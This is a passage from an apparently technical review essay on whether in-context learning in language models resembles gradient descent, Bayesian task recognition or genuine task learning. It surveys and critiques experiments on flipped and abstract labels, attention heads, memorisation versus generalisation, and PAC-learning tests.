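All these models had trained on regression and nothing else. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim about language models trained on ordinary text, namely that in-context learning is "implicit finetuning". If we drop the softmax, the output of an attention head for a query *q* can be written as

(*W*₀ + Δ*W*) *q*, with Δ*W* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ

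Here *W*₀ comes from the tokens of the test input, and the sum runs over the tokens of the demonstrations. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a sum of the same form, in which each term pairs an error with an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients". But the algebra holds whatever the values contain, so it doesn't show that they are errors.

The claim thus depends on their experiments, which compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. They used two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification datasets. Demonstrations in the prompt corrected 86% of the test errors that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. This overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a method that is nearly always right will share most of another method's successes however it works.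 On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model scored 92.7% with demonstrations and 73.9% after fine-tuning. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with zero for a random change.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in that second measure. It normalises vectors in a way that can give two random, unrelated changes a score of 0.25. Without the normalisation, the smaller model's average fell to 0.10. An untrained network, which cannot learn in context, scored at least as high on four of five datasets. The trained model did better on a corrected comparison of attention weights, but beat the untrained network on only three of the five datasets.

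Deutch and colleagues also noted that the two groups mean different things by "gradient descent". Von Oswald's group meant the gradient of a small linear function that the network represents internally, while Dai's group meant the gradient of the whole transformer. A forward pass could hardly compute the whole transformer's gradient, because the gradient for an early layer depends on the layers after it. When Deutch and colleagues updated each layer using only what was available at that layer, the similarity of attention outputs rose to 0.17, which is still low.

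### Do pretrained models do it?

The most extensive critique is *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* by Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (ICML 2024), which separates two hypotheses. The weaker is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger is that the equivalence holds for the weights that ordinary pretraining produces, on any well-defined task. Shen and colleagues argue that the regression studies support only the weaker hypothesis, because those models were tested on the same kind of task they were trained on. A language model's training text, by contrast, is not a long series of input-answer pairs from one family of functions. They concede that the stronger hypothesis may be too sweeping for anyone to defend, but the distinction is sound regardless of any result on regression.

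Shen and colleagues next object that von Oswald's construction needs key and query matrices made almost entirely of zeros. At the vector size of LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries would have to be zero, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the product of the two matrices has to match the construction, and two matrices without any zeros can have a very sparse product. Shen and colleagues also object that the construction divides by the number of demonstrations, which fixed weights cannot encode in advance. This is a real gap in the linear version, although softmax attention does something similar when it makes its shares add up to one.

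Shen and colleagues also consider the order of the demonstrations. Order makes no difference to full-batch gradient descent, because it averages over all the demonstrations before each update, but language models often give different answers when the same demonstrations are reordered. Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is probably not gradient descent, and they apply this conclusion to the work of both Dai's group and von Oswald's.

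The argument about order fails as stated against Dai and colleagues, because they fine-tuned on one demonstration at a time, in prompt order, so each update started from weights that the previous ones had changed. Deutch and colleagues make the same point. Shen and colleagues also tested one-at-a-time updates. Across ten orders of eight demonstrations, LLaMa-7B's output probabilities varied considerably more with in-context learning than with this fine-tuning. But this is a difference of degree, and the effect of order on fine-tuning depends on the learning rate.

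The argument does apply to von Oswald's construction, where the sum over demonstrations is the same in any order. It counts against the conjecture that language models work in the same way, but not against the regression results. Even against the conjecture, it shows only that full-batch gradient descent cannot be the whole computation. In a language model, the vectors for a later demonstration already reflect the earlier ones, and Gao and Gao found heads that respond to whichever label came last. A model could therefore combine a step that ignores order with components that are sensitive to it.

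Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMa-7B, using four text-classification datasets and one to eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer, then measured accuracy and looked at the ten most probable next tokens. Changing the order of the demonstrations altered in-context learning less than replacing it with any version of fine-tuning did. In-context learning was also usually more accurate than fine-tuning. On AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight demonstrations and 69% with 512.

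These results are strong evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against a small gradient step inside the network. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over a handful of examples, which risks overfitting, and a forward pass has room for far fewer steps. They also could not search every subset of weights for a hidden inner model, and they still consider the equivalence an open hypothesis.

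### A weight change for every prompt

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, which they revised in June 2026, return to the idea of an implicit weight change without assuming linear attention or regression prompts. Consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is *W*. Let *a* be the attention output at the test input when the model sees no context, and *a*′ the output when it does. Now define

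Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*), so (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*′. The MLP therefore produces the same output whether it has the context and the original weights or the changed weights and no context. The change has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. In a real transformer, a bias vector has to change as well. With that addition, the result extends to a whole stack of layers, and in a ten-layer model the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

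The identity shows that the effect of a context can always be expressed as a simple change to the MLP weights, Δ*W*. As Dherin and colleagues state, the network never computes Δ*W*, so the identity does not describe a process in the network. The change also depends on the test input, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all inputs.

The identity also doesn't show that the change is a gradient step in any informative sense. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the changes that occur as tokens arrive one by one as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any sequence of additive changes can be rewritten this way. For a change *G* to the weights *W* and a learning rate *h*, a gradient step on the loss −trace(*G*ᵀ*W*)/*h* is exactly *G*. Because this loss is built to fit the change, a step that lowers it need not reduce the error on any task.

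The change need not be an improvement, either. The identity holds for any prompt, including one full of wrong translations, and for a network with random weights. The evidence that the change can be useful comes from special cases. With suitably chosen linear-attention weights, the change reduces to von Oswald's gradient step. In regression experiments, the implicit changes lowered the test error much as fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions to the changes made by fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. The identity also applies to that network, but its implicit changes did not settle down as the context grew, unlike those with attention. The advantage of transformers must therefore lie in how attention computes *a*′, which the identity takes as given.

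## Recognising a known task or learning a new one

Dherin and colleagues could write down an implicit weight change for any prompt, even a useless one, so the existence of such a change doesn't show that the model learned anything from the demonstrations. The model might only have used them to recognise which of its existing tasks to perform, a possibility that Brown and colleagues left open for GPT-3. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed a theory in which in-context learning consists entirely of this kind of recognition.

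They assume that a hidden "concept" governs each document in the training text. In a short biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. A model that predicts such text well must infer the concept from the words so far, and a prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities calls for the same inference. The prediction is then an average over all the concepts *c* that the model knows:

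*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | *c*, prompt) · *p*(*c* | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight *p*(*c* | prompt) is proportional to the product of how common the concept *c* was in training and how well it predicts the demonstrations.

Suppose a model has learned two ways of labelling film reviews, the ordinary way and a reversed way in which praise is labelled "negative". After training, it assigns ordinary labelling nine times the probability of reversed labelling. The demonstrations in the prompt use reversed labels. Because real text contains some wrong labels, each demonstration favours the reversed task by only 3 to 1.

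| Demonstrations | Odds, ordinary to reversed | Probability of the reversed task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 90% |

The last column rises like a learning curve even though the model had both tasks from the start, so rising accuracy alone can't show whether a model is recognising a known task or learning a new one. The same arithmetic applies to GPT-3's fifty worked sums. If each favoured the right task by only 1.1 to 1, all fifty together would shift the odds by a factor of more than 100.

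Prompts often join demonstrations in ways that ordinary text does not, such as moving from Einstein's nationality straight to Mahatma Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still become as accurate as possible with enough demonstrations, provided that each one reveals more about the concept than these unnatural transitions obscure. The proof assumes that the concept occurred in training. In an experiment with small transformers trained on artificial text generated from five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but not when the prompts came from five new concepts. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Shen and colleagues cited sensitivity to order as evidence against the gradient descent account, but it also appears in these models, whose training data fit the Bayesian account.

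Much of the disagreement comes from the word "learning", which can mean improvement, acquisition or retention. A model improves if its predictions get better as it sees more data. It acquires a mapping if it gains one it did not already have, and it retains the mapping if it can still use it later. The film-review model improves without acquiring anything. In-context learning rules out retention by definition. The experiments on few-shot prompts mostly concern acquisition.

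### Random, flipped and invented labels

If a model learns a mapping from inputs to labels from its demonstrations, wrong labels should mislead it. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, replacing the correct labels in each prompt's 16 demonstrations with random choices from the same set of labels. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, scores usually fell by no more than 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most models still did better than with no demonstrations.

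Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. They wrote that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels, but that they do learn if adapting to these other features counts.

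However, random labels are a weak test of whether a model can use the pairing. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct. In the film-review example, each correct label would shift the odds towards the ordinary task as far as an incorrect one shifts them away, so the evidence would tend to cancel out and leave the model with its prior. Some effects were also much larger than the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial sentences. Min and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only six of the datasets.

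When every label in the prompt is flipped, all the demonstrations support the reversed rule. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this on six datasets with two labels each, using 16 demonstrations per class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed rule more than three quarters of the time. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers.

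Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but that can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance, and they grouped it with the "small" models because it behaved like them. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. The comparison within the PaLM family is more reliable, since its three models had the same training data. Training also mattered, since the versions of PaLM further trained on tasks phrased as instructions never fell below chance on flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made the accuracy of LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse, if they had beaten chance to begin with.

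These experiments show that many models do use the pairing of inputs and labels, but they don't show that models learn new tasks. A model may already know the reversed version of a familiar task, as in the film-review example. Invented labels come closer to testing whether models learn something new. When Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", large models lost much less accuracy than small ones. On RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion.

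Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, combined these approaches and introduced the terms "task recognition" and "task learning". Under pure task recognition, a model would give the same answer if it saw the inputs and the labels in two separate lists, without knowing which belonged together. Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of labels on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters:

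- **Correct labels**, which allow both recognition and learning.
- **Random labels**, which leave only recognition.
- **Abstract labels** such as numbers or letters, assigned afresh for every prompt and shown without a description of the task, so that a model has to learn the pairing.

Accuracy with random labels was above chance even in small models, but it barely improved with model size or with more demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points and the smallest OPT model by about 5. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower but rose with model size and with more demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

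Pan and colleagues define task recognition more narrowly than the Bayesian account does. In the film-review example, only the pairing of reviews with labels shows that the task is reversed, so they would call the change of answer task learning even though the model only switches between tasks it knows. They acknowledge that a model might relate abstract labels to concepts from its training, which could be "an advanced form" of task recognition. The circuit that Gao and Gao found for invented labels fits this description, since it attached new labels only to distinctions the model already represented. The model does acquire a new name for an existing category, because it could not have learned from its training text that "1" means a favourable review in this particular prompt.

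### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Pan and colleagues changed the prompts but did not look inside the models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for recognising a task and for learning one, mainly in Meta's Llama3-8B. They compared each head's output with the directions that raise the logits of the possible labels. Recognition heads favour the labels as a group over other words, while learning heads favour the correct label over the other labels.

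They then removed the top 3% of heads of each kind. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels, right or wrong, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30 points but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10, so the model still usually gave a valid label, though often the wrong one.

Yang and colleagues found further evidence that the two abilities are separate by changing the prompts. Scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts left no mapping to learn, and removing the learning heads then made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, removing the recognition heads did much less damage than before. Induction heads overlapped far more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads, which makes sense if induction heads mainly copy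 candidate labels.

"Recognition" here means knowing the set of allowed answers, which is only part of knowing the task. The learning heads are also harder to interpret than their name suggests, because they attend mostly to the test input rather than the demonstrations, and the score used to identify them does not depend on whether the mapping came from training or from the prompt. A head that had learned in training that "dreadful" goes with "negative" could score highly. The scrambling experiment shows that the heads' contribution depends on intelligible demonstrations, but it does not show that the mapping is new.

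### When training favours memorising

Nobody can list every task in a large language model's training text, so researchers often study small transformers whose training tasks they control. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained such models on varying numbers of tasks from a family. They compared the models' behaviour with that of two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over the tasks seen in training, and the generalising predictor has one over the whole family.

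One of their settings used urns of coloured balls, where each urn is a task. For example, the training urns might contain either 80% or 20% red balls, while the prompt comes from a new urn with 60%. After 60 red and 40 blue draws, the memorising predictor assigns almost all of its probability to the 80% urn, and more draws would only increase that share. It therefore predicts red with a probability of 80%. The generalising predictor estimates the new urn's proportions, essentially by counting the balls and adding one imaginary ball of each colour, and gives red a probability of 61/102, or about 60%.

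The trained transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few training tasks and like the generalising one when there were many. In between, they first generalised and then went over to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

log odds of memorising = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Here *N* is the amount of training and Δ*L* is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training tasks. Δ*K* is the penalty for its greater complexity, which grows with the number of tasks it stores. The penalty outweighs the advantage in fit at first, but that advantage grows with *N*. With three constants fitted in each setting, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. Models with wider MLPs memorised more, apparently because the penalty for complexity was smaller for them.

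The results explain why the model that Xie and colleagues trained on only five concepts failed completely on new ones, whereas the regression model that Garg and colleagues trained on 10,000 weight vectors did much better than it would have by picking the best of those vectors. They also show that the Bayesian account does not limit a model to recognising known tasks, because a prior over a whole family of tasks includes ones the model has never seen. However, Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings where two predictors explain nearly all of the models' behaviour, and language has no such well-defined family of tasks.

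In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind the two kinds of behaviour. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences built from ten possible states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each task is a table of these probabilities. To generalise, the models used an induction head, which here averages over everything that followed the current state earlier in the sequence. To memorise, they used a different circuit that encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the results into a "task vector", and passes that vector to an MLP, which produces the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector with one from another sequence, the model made predictions for the other sequence's task.

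They also found two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Below about 94 tasks, the memorising circuit forms first and the induction head never develops. Above that, the induction head forms first, but with enough training the model eventually memorises the tasks anyway. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the first threshold, which supports the idea that the outcome depends on which circuit forms first. Above the second threshold, which they estimate at about 7,000 tasks, the model seems unable to store all the tasks, so it would keep generalising however long it trained.

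Gibson and colleagues call the memorising circuit a "task recognition head", although it includes several components. With a large enough task vector and sufficiently varied training, the same kind of circuit could also generalise to new tasks. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model is only recognising a known task. The induction heads in this experiment belong to the generalising circuit, but in Llama3-8B they mostly helped to identify the allowed labels, so their presence doesn't show whether a model is recognising a task or learning one.

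### Learning by a formal definition

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) applies a standard definition of learning from computer science, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, to language models. Under this definition, a learner has learned a task if its error on new examples stays below a chosen limit with a chosen high probability. The definition does not specify how the learner stores what it has seen, so a model with fixed weights can count as a learner if we treat the demonstrations in the prompt as its training data. Whether a particular model meets the definition is an empirical question.

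De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. These models all predate the current generation, and the study excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The nine tasks included checking whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a route leads through a maze. Most tasks used artificial symbols to limit how much the models could rely on their training. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt.

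Accuracy generally improved with more demonstrations, and the best averages often required 50 or 100. With enough demonstrations, prompts with random words as instructions did nearly as well as those with sensible instructions. Part of the improvement was only in format, because De Wynter counted badly formatted answers as wrong. With two demonstrations and no instructions, the models averaged around 20% or less on several yes-or-no tasks, far below guessing. The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 61% for recognising reversed strings, a task on which a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 72%.

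Accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the demonstrations. On average, the decline was more than three times as steep when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning as when they contained only demonstrations. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but is not robust. But this test is stricter than ordinary PAC learning, in which training and test examples come from the same distribution. The conventional methods that de Wynter used for comparison also got worse under these shifts on every task but one, so the weakness is not unique to language models. The successes also do not clearly show that the models learned new tasks, because parity and string reversal are textbook exercises that a model may recognise even in unfamiliar symbols.

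In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models on patterns built from random tokens rather than on textbook problems. In one task, a random sequence appears once and then begins again after a gap, and the model has to continue it. In others, the model has to pick out the token at a certain position or label a list by whether it contains a particular token. The models could follow such patterns, although the exact sequences are very unlikely to have occurred in training. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation.

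But performance dropped when the patterns consisted of rarer tokens. A symbolic algorithm for copying would treat every token alike, so they also conclude that the models do not run such an algorithm. That conclusion depends on how strictly one defines an algorithm. A model gets less practice with rare tokens and may represent them poorly. If so, even a sound copying procedure would make more mistakes on them. The experiment does show that what a model can learn from a prompt depends on its training, even when the pattern is new.
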